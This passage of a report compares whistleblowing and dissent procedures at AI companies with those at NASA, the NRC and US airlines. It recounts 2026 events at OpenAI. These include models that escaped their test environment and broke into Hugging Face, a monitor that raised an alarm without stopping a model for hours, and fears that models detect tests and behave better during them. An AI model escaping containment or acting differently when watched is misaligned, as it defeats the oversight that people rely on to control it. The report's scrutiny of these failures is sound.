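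Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects some people who go public. OpenAI summarises the conditions in the appendix. The employee must meet one of three:

1. She has already reported the concern, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
2. She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
3. She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone might hide or destroy the evidence.

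OpenAI's wording of the first condition, a report made "internally and/or to a competent authority", could mislead an employee because it suggests that an internal report is enough. The Directive requires her to have reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally. An employee who relied on OpenAI's summary and went straight from the Integrity Line to a newspaper could lose her protection.

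The first condition is also too slow for a six-week test. An authority normally has three months to respond, and up to six in justified cases. If the engineer reported to the company first, she could wait half a year or more before she was free to speak publicly. To speak sooner, she would have to show that the danger was imminent or manifest, or that the third condition applied, and a court might later disagree.

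### Why one US ruling favours going outside first

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law that rewards and protects people who report breaches of securities law, gives employees a reason not to rely on internal escalation. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre owner Digital Realty, said the company dismissed him after he told senior managers about suspected breaches. He had not told the SEC. He sued under the act, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

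Suppose a company fires an employee for telling her manager about a securities violation. Under the ruling, she can sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank only if she had also reported the violation to the SEC before she was fired. She can report to both on the same day, but a careful lawyer will tell her not to report only to her manager. The ruling in Digital Realty's favor gave employees of every company a reason to call the regulator before the company has had a chance to fix the problem.

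Other laws narrow the gap left by the federal ruling. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects internal reports of fraud, though mainly at publicly traded companies. It gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and does not offer the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that California's labour code protects employees who report a breach of any law, either internally or to a government agency.

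Dodd-Frank also covers only securities law. To use it, someone worried about an unsafe model has to argue that the company misled investors about the danger. This may help explain why Frances Haugen, Zatko and Baig all took concerns about safety or security to a financial regulator.

It is hard to tell how many people have reported outside their companies because of the ruling. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC rewards had first reported internally, according to the agency's 2021 figures as cited by AIWI, but many of them may have done so before 2018, since cases can take years. AIWI also says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had reported internally first. The two figures cover different groups. If they covered the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight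 to the SEC, but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher risk for internal reporters makes sense, because a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. This advice is sensible for the employee, but if many people go straight to a regulator, companies will hear about fewer problems early enough to fix them.

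A federal bill would reduce the conflict between protecting oneself and telling the company. As introduced, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report internally as well as those who go to the government. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with some support from both parties. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that much would depend on how such a law defined risk. A law based on public health might cover some catastrophes but not, for instance, an AI system that is dangerously good at persuading people.

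Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged legislators to strengthen the bills before them. In October, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, argued that the dismissals showed the danger of letting AI companies police themselves (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

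## OpenAI in 2026: unheeded security warnings and three dismissals

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. By the employees' account, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and OpenAI added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a version of a New York Times article based partly on the messages, describes the exchange. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

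The two employees got an answer, but it was about the launch date rather than their concern that the monitoring might be inadequate. Scott Campbell gave Ed Pierson a similar answer at Boeing when he said he could not stop production. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone without responsibility for the launch looked into the monitoring. OpenAI's current policy might not have helped, because its reviewers ask whether the right people decided with enough information. Top executives had the warning when they made the decision, so the reviewers could have closed the case.

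The break-in suggests that the employees were right to worry. The breakout went on for months before anyone caught it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but better monitoring of the tests the employees wrote about might not have caught it sooner. Business Standard's version includes no reply from OpenAI, which might say that it had other safeguards or that those tests were not the ones that went wrong.

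The story mentions no punishment. The two employees spoke to the newspaper anonymously and without permission after internal escalation had failed. The story appeared on September 29, 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It was too late to prevent the break-in, but the public learned that executives had been warned.

Outsiders also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Independent security researchers told the newspaper they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said the company at first ignored their reports. Shane Jones had a similar complaint about the flaw he reported to OpenAI in 2023. Flaws that expose internal messages also matter to employees who want to raise a concern, since anyone who can read those messages may be able to read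 a confidential report.

That summer, responsibility for examining such a warning inside OpenAI also became less clear. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web. Spreading out the work could help, because specialists who sit with the engineers may spot problems sooner and a central team can end up merely filing warnings. But a specialist inside a product team may have the same deadline as the manager who turned the employee down.

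### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

After the break-in, OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records: METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for their investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

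All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can keep monitoring a model's "chain of thought" (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for signs of bad behaviour. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

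Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their dismissals in posts on X and in a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the posts.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong or put it in writing |
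| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers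 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

By their own account, Korbak and Balesni discussed sensitive work with outsiders, and Wang opened an email not meant for her. They and OpenAI disagree about whether this broke any rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

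OpenAI did not disclose what information it believed the three dismissed people had mishandled. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought this mattered a great deal. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step, though he did not believe safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret.

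OpenAI's explanations also leave METR's role unclear. The company did not connect the dismissals with METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the work with an evaluator, so by that account some of it presumably happened during that work. This would fit what Korbak says he heard when he was dismissed.

The three wrote that until the week of the dismissals, OpenAI's employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They do not describe managers rejecting a warning that they then took to the press. On September 1, The Information had reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model might have made the model harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo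 that someone had shared, but say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

### Where authorised contact with evaluators ends

Much of the dispute is about how much an employee may tell outsiders whom the company has invited in. In a hypothetical case, METR asks how long OpenAI's alerts went unread, and the answer is in a log that also describes an unreleased model. An employee who sends the whole log gives away a secret. If he sends an extract, METR has to trust that he left out nothing important, even though its job is to check the company's account. Asking a lawyer about every file would be safe but slow.

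A written rule could settle most such cases by specifying what evaluators may see and who has to approve it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI called the policies clear, but an unnamed research leader at the company "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations in an internal memo. One recommendation was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which suggests the rules on this were unclear. OpenAI's position makes more sense if the violations were mostly of other rules, but that can't be confirmed without the missing details.

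Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raised the same question. He too had sent outside researchers a document with a sensitive detail removed, which he says employees often did. If employees learn what they may share only when the company dismisses someone for sharing too much, cautious employees will tell evaluators less than the company would allow.

An employee who told only METR about a danger might have no protection under California's SB 53, because METR appears to be neither a public authority nor part of the company.

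### The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies

On October 8, the three published their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm that employees could raise concerns internally and externally. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they did not ask for their jobs back or for a review of the dismissals.

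Management responded quickly. In a memo on October 7, the day before the letter became public, the research leader assured staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On October 9 OpenAI said publicly that it agreed with the recommendations, NPR reported.

These replies came from the company whose decision was in question, and they do not show whether the safety bodies examined or answered the letter. The Safety and Security Committee was in a better position to reassure employees because its members are directors. One of them was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he warned of a risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near future, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. The committee could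 read the investigation file and tell employees whether safety concerns had played any part in the dismissals, without publishing secrets.

### A petition and a promise of access

Employees had also raised their concerns collectively. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". A company can't easily punish 394 people at once, so signing a petition is safer than sending an email alone. But unlike a report to a compliance office, a petition does not oblige anyone to investigate or reply.

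The petition's effect is unclear. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's own safety framework was meant to produce such decisions, so the slowdown might have happened without the petition. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and some other technology executives supported him. President Trump called the idea a "hoax". In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reported that both companies had continued developing more powerful systems.

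Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Korbak and colleagues describe this as ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with such access could notice a problem that nobody had dared to report, and they would have no launch date to meet. They would still need the company to let them in and employees to explain what they were looking at, and they would learn less if those employees feared dismissal for saying too much.

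Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On October 9 the company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to NPR.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon criticized the whole industry when he resigned on September 8, aged 27, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also thought private companies should not decide on their own to build such systems.

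Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about what would happen later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Some people online have argued that anyone who resigns from an AI company over safety should disclose how much stock they own. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, but that gave him little reason to attack both companies.

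Neither Mills nor Stanciuc reports whether Coxon had raised his concerns with managers first. If he had, he might have found that they already agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

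Anthropic's leaders therefore did not need Coxon to tell them about the danger. They disagreed with him about whether to keep building while rivals did, which is a decision for the chief executive and the board. Coxon wanted the whole race to stop, but they could decide only for Anthropic. A better hotline would not have resolved the disagreement or given them authority over other companies.

Coxon told a New York City Council hearing on October 5 that companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The council was considering a package of AI safety bills, and its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

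### David Robinson and the culture at OpenAI

David Robinson mainly criticized his former employer, OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On October 3, after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He objected to the company's habit of releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards when problems appeared, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

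Robinson wrote that his colleagues "work hard, and try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and he thought people were too rushed to consider major changes. He concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside the company, 华尔街见闻 reported.

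One of his examples bears on the two employees' warning about monitoring. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm without shutting down the model, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training by hand. More monitoring alone would not have been enough in that incident, because someone also had to be ready to act on the alarm.

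OpenAI replied to the essay that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The August slowdown supports this, but it doesn't address Robinson's point that the company lacks experience with dangerous technology.

The Express Tribune does not report whether Robinson had pressed for these changes inside OpenAI. His job gave him plenty of opportunity to do so, but his remark about sprinting suggests he thought such proposals had little chance. A complaint about a company's whole culture is also hard to file as a report, because it doesn't identify a broken rule and OpenAI's reviewers need a particular decision to examine.

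### Staff fears at OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 24 Axios reported that many of these worries persisted inside both companies, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with their internal discussions. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report, researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. Some experts were confident that people could. Others thought the companies should stop training new models for now, and were most worried about models the public had not yet seen.

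The interviewees also worried that models can detect a test and behave better during it. This makes a concern harder to resolve, because the company may get a reassuring result from a careful test and still not know how the model behaves outside it.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will not speed up training or release until it is confident enough about safety and human control. But the company's own leaders decide whether it has met that standard, and some of their researchers evidently judge the risk differently.

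The New Voice of Ukraine does not report whether the people Axios interviewed had used a hotline, written to a director or only argued with their managers. People who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews can't show how widespread these fears are.

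## NASA, the US nuclear regulator and airlines: dissent procedures that end in a decision

Researchers and executives at an AI company can disagree about a safety test for months without anyone having to settle the matter. At NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, an employee who objects to a technical decision can make a senior official rule on it. Many US airlines have a committee that must decide what to do about each safety report from an employee. All three procedures leave written records, even of concerns that never became scandals. Private companies seldom publish anything comparable.

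### Engineers who do not answer to the project

NASA's present rules grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. When Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. On February 1 Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the current system as carrying out that recommendation.

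At NASA, technical authorities for engineering, safety and health oversee projects on behalf of the whole agency. NASA's Administrator formally delegates their power to them, and the projects they oversee do not fund them, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). A project manager who dislikes a chief engineer's objection therefore can't cut the engineer's budget. At Boeing, by contrast, the employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf reported for years to the heads of their own programmes.

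Anyone at NASA who disagrees with a decision can raise a formal dissent, which the agency called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a staff briefing, defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that the person thinks "is not in the best interests of NASA". The disagreement must also be important enough to need a timely ruling from higher management. A dissent can go up level by level to the Administrator. An older briefing, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, distinguishes dissent from milder objections such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

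The technical authorities are responsible for moving each dissent through the process. In a memo on their duties, NASA also told its centres to document every formal dissent and report it to managers at least two levels above the original decision. That helps when an employee's boss made the decision and the next manager up has already backed it. Each centre must keep a list of its dissents showing how far each one went, so unanswered dissents should at least be visible.

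### STS-119 and the broken valve

The shuttle Discovery's flight to the International Space Station in early 2009, STS-119, shows how this independence can work before a launch. Each shuttle had three valves that fed hydrogen gas from the engines back to the fuel tank to maintain the tank's pressure. After Endeavour flew in November 2008, an X-ray on December 19 pointed to damage to one of its valves. A fragment had broken off the poppet, a tapered plug that moves up and down to control the flow. It was the first such failure in flight, according to NASA's *Getting to Yes* (2013), though two similar failures had occurred in ground tests in the early 1990s. If a fragment punctured a pipe during the climb to orbit, hydrogen could leak.

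NASA could not simply buy new valves. Only twelve flight-certified valves existed, nine in the three shuttles and three kept as spares. Nobody had made them for years, and NASA had closed the facility that tested them.

NASA had planned to launch Discovery on February 12. At the flight readiness review on February 3, the engineering and safety organisations objected that significant work remained. Managers moved the launch to February 19 at the earliest so that engineers could develop a better case for flying with the valves (Bergin, 2009, *Understanding the threats*). The work included impact tests to find out what a loose fragment could do.

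The main confrontation came at a second review, on February 20. The shuttle programme recommended accepting the risk, flying with the valves already installed, and leaving further modelling, full testing and a possible redesign until after the mission. Several participants had come intending to dissent, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009). Harwood reported in *Shuttle launch put on hold* (2009) that after 13 hours the managers still had no consensus and declined to set a launch date. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the meeting, told SpaceNews, "We were not driven by schedule pressure and did the right thing."

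NASA then replaced Discovery's valves and inspected the new ones with eddy currents, which are small electric currents that a nearby coil induces in the metal and that a crack disturbs. *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) reported high confidence by early March that the three replacements had no cracks. A third review cleared the launch for March 11 at the earliest, 27 days after the original date. An unrelated hydrogen leak then delayed the launch until March 15.

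The objectors were right that NASA did not yet understand the problem. Laboratory work showed that Endeavour's poppet had failed from fatigue cracks, which had most likely started during ground testing. Many other poppets had cracked over the shuttle's history. Discovery might still have flown safely with its first set of valves. The programme had proposed to do much of the research after the flight, but the delay let engineers reduce the uncertainty beforehand.

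The objectors had seats at the meeting that decided on the launch, and Gerstenmaier needed a better answer than the programme had given him. No formal dissent had to reach the Administrator. By contrast, Ed Pierson's request to stop Boeing's production line went to the manager responsible for keeping it running.

NASA also had advantages that many employers lack. Nobody disputed that the valve had broken, because engineers had the pieces. The agency had already lost two shuttles and their crews, and it faced no immediate threat of losing customers to a competitor.

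A dissenting engineer also needs someone to run the tests. *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026) reports that NASA employees say they lost vital equipment and staff for building spacecraft because of abrupt relocations in 2026. If they are right, a future chair might hold a launch for a test that NASA can no longer perform quickly.

### How a differing professional opinion works

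The NRC has a more formal procedure, the differing professional opinion, which an employee can start without taking part in any meeting. Employees use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted, and use a separate non-concurrence process for drafts still under review. The steps below come from an NRC directive (2023), with time targets in business days. The agency has since shortened those targets drastically.

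| Step | Who acts | Target in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the filing | Programme manager, with the director of enforcement | 10 days |
| Try to settle it informally | The employee and the official who would rule | 10 days |
| Appoint a panel | Programme manager, director of enforcement, the official and the employee | 10 days |
| Investigate and report | Panel, normally of three | 75 days |
| Issue a written decision | Usually the head of the office or region that took the position | 30 days |
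| File an appeal | The employee | 15 days |
| Rule on the appeal | Executive director for operations, or the commissioners | 77 days |

If everyone took the full time, the employee would wait 227 business days, or more than ten months, for a final answer.

Employees normally have to discuss the disagreement informally before they file. They must then identify the document that contains the official position, explain what could go wrong if the agency keeps that position, and propose an alternative. They can do this during working hours. They cannot file anonymously, but a manager or the programme manager can file for them and relay messages.

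The employee can also rank preferred panel members, and the panel should normally include one of them. The chair should usually come from outside the office handling the case and can never be the employee's immediate boss or that boss's supervisor. As far as possible, the panel should also exclude anyone who helped form the disputed position. Its members first write a short summary of the issues and ask the employee to agree to it, which makes it harder for them to answer an easier question than the one the employee asked. The panel may not consider the employee's motives or qualifications.

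The panel can only recommend. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally decides, so the person ruling at this stage still has a stake in the answer. But that official has to explain the ruling in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it, and the employee also receives the panel's report. If the official overrules the three specialists on the panel, their disagreement is therefore on record for the appeal. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the NRC's allows an appeal. The executive director hears most appeals, and the commissioners hear those from offices that report directly to them. No new panel is required, and the decision on appeal is final within the agency.

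An official who orders changes must set dates for them and tell the employee when the work is finished. Employees must carry out the agency's final position even if they still disagree, but they can take a safety concern to Congress or the NRC's inspector general at any time.

When a case closes, the employee can ask the agency to release the file, but the official who decided the case makes the final decision on what to publish. Released files can be useful. In June 2010, the NRC (2010) released papers from a 2008 opinion about how it planned to close a long-running safety issue. The papers include the panel's appointment and the office director's statement for the appeal.

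### Opinions that succeeded and failed

The procedure protects employees who think the NRC has been too strict as well as those who think it has been too lenient. After an inspection in June 2017, the NRC cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for five violations. An NRC employee filed an opinion arguing that the citations were unjustified, and the panel agreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. A different panel upheld an employee's complaint that the agency had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia nuclear plant in Washington state. The specialists on both panels told their own agency it was wrong, but they had no power to reverse its decisions.

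Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, had less success. He argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC replied that the plant had already been analysed for shaking at least as strong. It rejected his opinion and then, in September 2014, his appeal. The Associated Press had reported on the opinion the month before, so a procedure with a panel and an appeal did not keep the dispute inside the agency. Peck did get reasoned answers from two levels of management. By the test for a resolved concern, the success of the process depends on how independent those answers were, and his critics and supporters could reasonably disagree about that.

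The NRC handles about ten or fewer differing opinions and non-concurrences a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), which is very few for an agency that makes thousands of decisions a year. The number may be low because informal discussion settles nearly every disagreement, or because employees are afraid to speak up.

The agency has long worried about employees' fear of retaliation. A special review panel at the NRC (2002) recommended steps to reduce that fear, along with a new right of appeal. A 2018 study examined reprisals and the "chilling effect" on people with differing views, and the agency used it and staff surveys when it rewrote the directive in 2023. The directive forbids reprisals, bars managers from counting a filing against anyone in a performance review, and lists seven places to complain. It doesn't include figures on how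 many employees were afraid or how many had reason to be. A rule against reprisals also can't do much about a manager who stops giving someone interesting work.

### The NRC's new deadlines

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It set a target of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence, which had historically taken 59. Congress had told the agency in the 2024 ADVANCE Act to keep the effect of these disputes on its schedules in proportion to their importance for safety. The Trump administration had also ordered the NRC to speed up its work.

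Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow and that "many of these issues are not all that safety significant." After a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, published its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), which also recommended handling such issues faster and scaling the response to their safety significance.

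A good review can now be much faster, because panel members will work on it full time until they finish instead of doing it on top of their normal jobs. The agency will also rank each concern by its safety significance and check whether it has answered the same one before. King says the changes won't make reviews less thorough. But the agency tried the new process on only two cases before the launch, both non-concurrences. They took an average of 7.5 business days, which is impressive but a poor guide to how long a dispute that needs new experiments would take. NASA's engineers needed about four weeks just to get three valves ready to fly. In 2023 the NRC warned in its own directive against letting the schedule drive these reviews.

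Ranking the concerns creates another difficulty, because the employee and the agency may disagree about how dangerous something is. A concern with a low initial ranking would then get the least time and attention. The new procedure would be safer if the employee could contest the ranking before the panel began.

The panels also need specialists who had no part in the disputed decision, and the NRC has fewer to choose from. According to ProPublica, more than 400 people left the agency between President Trump's return to office and March 2026, with especially heavy losses among reactor safety teams and staff with at least ten years' experience. The agency hired nearly 60 people in the administration's first year, compared with nearly 350 in the last year of the Biden administration.

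The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook, including its rules on radiation exposure, which gives staff more to disagree about. On September 18, 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the agency for every differing opinion and non-concurrence about the rewrite, with managers' replies, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They could ask for specific documents because the NRC's dissent procedure creates them. At most companies, a legislator would have to request all emails about a subject, and the objection might never have been written down.

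But the public does not always see such records. When NRC staff proposed cutting inspection hours at nuclear plants by 38%, the agency withheld a colleague's non-concurrence and the response to it.

### Airlines and honest mistakes

The Aviation Safety Action Program deals with a different obstacle. The person who knows about a problem may have caused it. Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and descends too early, notices, and climbs back before anyone is in danger. She may be the only person who ever knows, and she could lose her licence if she reports the mistake. But if she stays silent, the next crew will use the same chart.

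Under the programme, she reports it to a manager at the airline, who passes it to an event review committee with one representative each from the airline, her union and the FAA. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what to correct, which might mean extra training for her and a new chart for everyone. The members try to agree unanimously. If they can't agree on a possible rule violation, the FAA's representative decides.

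The FAA forgoes some punishment in return for information. According to *AC 120-66C* (2020), its guidance on the programme, the agency's policy is not to take enforcement action when companies find violations themselves, disclose them and promptly fix them. Employees whose reports the committee accepts get similar protection. That protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. The guidance also gives committees discretion over late reports, so a pilot who realises a week later that she made a mistake does not automatically lose protection.

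The programme began as a test for pilots at one airline, and the FAA published its first guidance in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. By 2009 there were 172 agreements, covering mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants as well as pilots. Airlines and unions join voluntarily, so this growth suggests both sides found the programme useful.

The programme's effect on accidents is harder to establish. Fatal accidents at US airlines became much rarer over the same years, but airlines also installed better collision and terrain warnings and improved their training. The programme is still valuable because it brings in reports of mistakes that no inspector would otherwise have discovered.

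Trust can also break down. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on discipline, and it was not restored until 2009. Everyone still thought the reports were useful, but pilots would not send them without protection from punishment by the airline as well as by the FAA.

The programme also suits reports of specific errors better than disputes over design. A committee can investigate a missed checklist item without accusing anyone senior. But an engineer who thinks an entire aircraft design is unsafe needs a technical ruling, and immunity for an honest mistake doesn't help her. The programme that the expert panel on Boeing wanted at every site would therefore help factory workers who report errors and defects more than engineers in disputes like Curtis Ewbank's.

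### Private companies in a race

Private airlines compete fiercely and still have such procedures, so competition does not make them impossible. But all US airlines answer to the same regulator, which can ground any of them. An airline that ignores a dangerous report may save money in the short term and lose far more after an inspection. AI companies have no regulator with comparable power over each model, and while one company investigates a report, a rival can release its product.

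The FAA's bargain would also be hard to copy because AI engineers don't need a licence, so government agencies have no licensing penalty to waive. Engineers fear losing their jobs, and only the employer or a law against retaliation can protect them from that. The three-party committee could still be useful. If an outside evaluator sat on it and saw each report from the start, executives could not control everything the evaluator learned, and employees would not have to guess how much they were allowed to disclose.

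The NRC's kind of panel would be easier to adopt. Suppose a company had ten cases a year, each with three specialists working full time for 21 business days, the longest of the agency's new targets. That comes to 630 working days a year, less than the work of three full-time employees. The company would also have to pay for tests, but the cost of staff is not a good reason to have no panel.

A better objection is that reviews could delay releases. If each case held up a release for a month, employees could slow the company just by filing, and managers would press them not to. The NRC avoids this by leaving its existing position in force during the review. At an AI company, that rule could mean that the panel reported after the model had been released. A sound answer after the test would have been too late for the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring during testing.

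NASA's example suggests that companies could hear objections in the release meeting itself. A company could require its safety specialists to state in writing whether they agree with a release, and require someone outside the product team to settle any disagreement before launch. Most releases would go ahead on time, but a serious dispute might delay one for weeks, as happened with STS-119. A company that would never accept such a delay can't claim that its safety reviewers have the power to stop a release.

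The company would also have to put its decision in writing. The NRC's procedure requires a signed document that the employee can challenge, whereas technology companies often make decisions in meetings, chat messages or emails like the one about MCAS at Boeing. A short record of the decision, the evidence and the name of the person responsible would give an objector something to appeal. The company could leave trade secrets out of any published version, as the NRC can with sensitive material.

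Regulators can check whether such a system works in private companies. The NRC (2026) sent a public letter to Holtec, a private nuclear company, after NRC inspectors found a "Chilled Work Environment", meaning that employees were reluctant to raise concerns. The letter did not depend on an accident or on an insider going to the press.

The final appeal would be the hardest part for companies to copy. At NASA it goes to the Administrator, who wants missions to fly but does not own shares in them. At most companies it would naturally go to the chief executive, who may have promised investors the disputed release. A board committee would be a better choice if it could hear the employee directly, hire its own experts and delay the release while they worked.

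## Hotlines and ombuds offices: evidence from many organisations

Few companies have anything like the NRC's review panels, but an employee whose manager dismisses a concern can usually go to a more senior manager or a hotline, and at some companies to an ombudsperson. Surveys, the case notes of a British advice line and the records of hotline operators cover millions of such attempts, including many that never became public and so are missing from news reports about whistleblowers.

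### How many people try inside first

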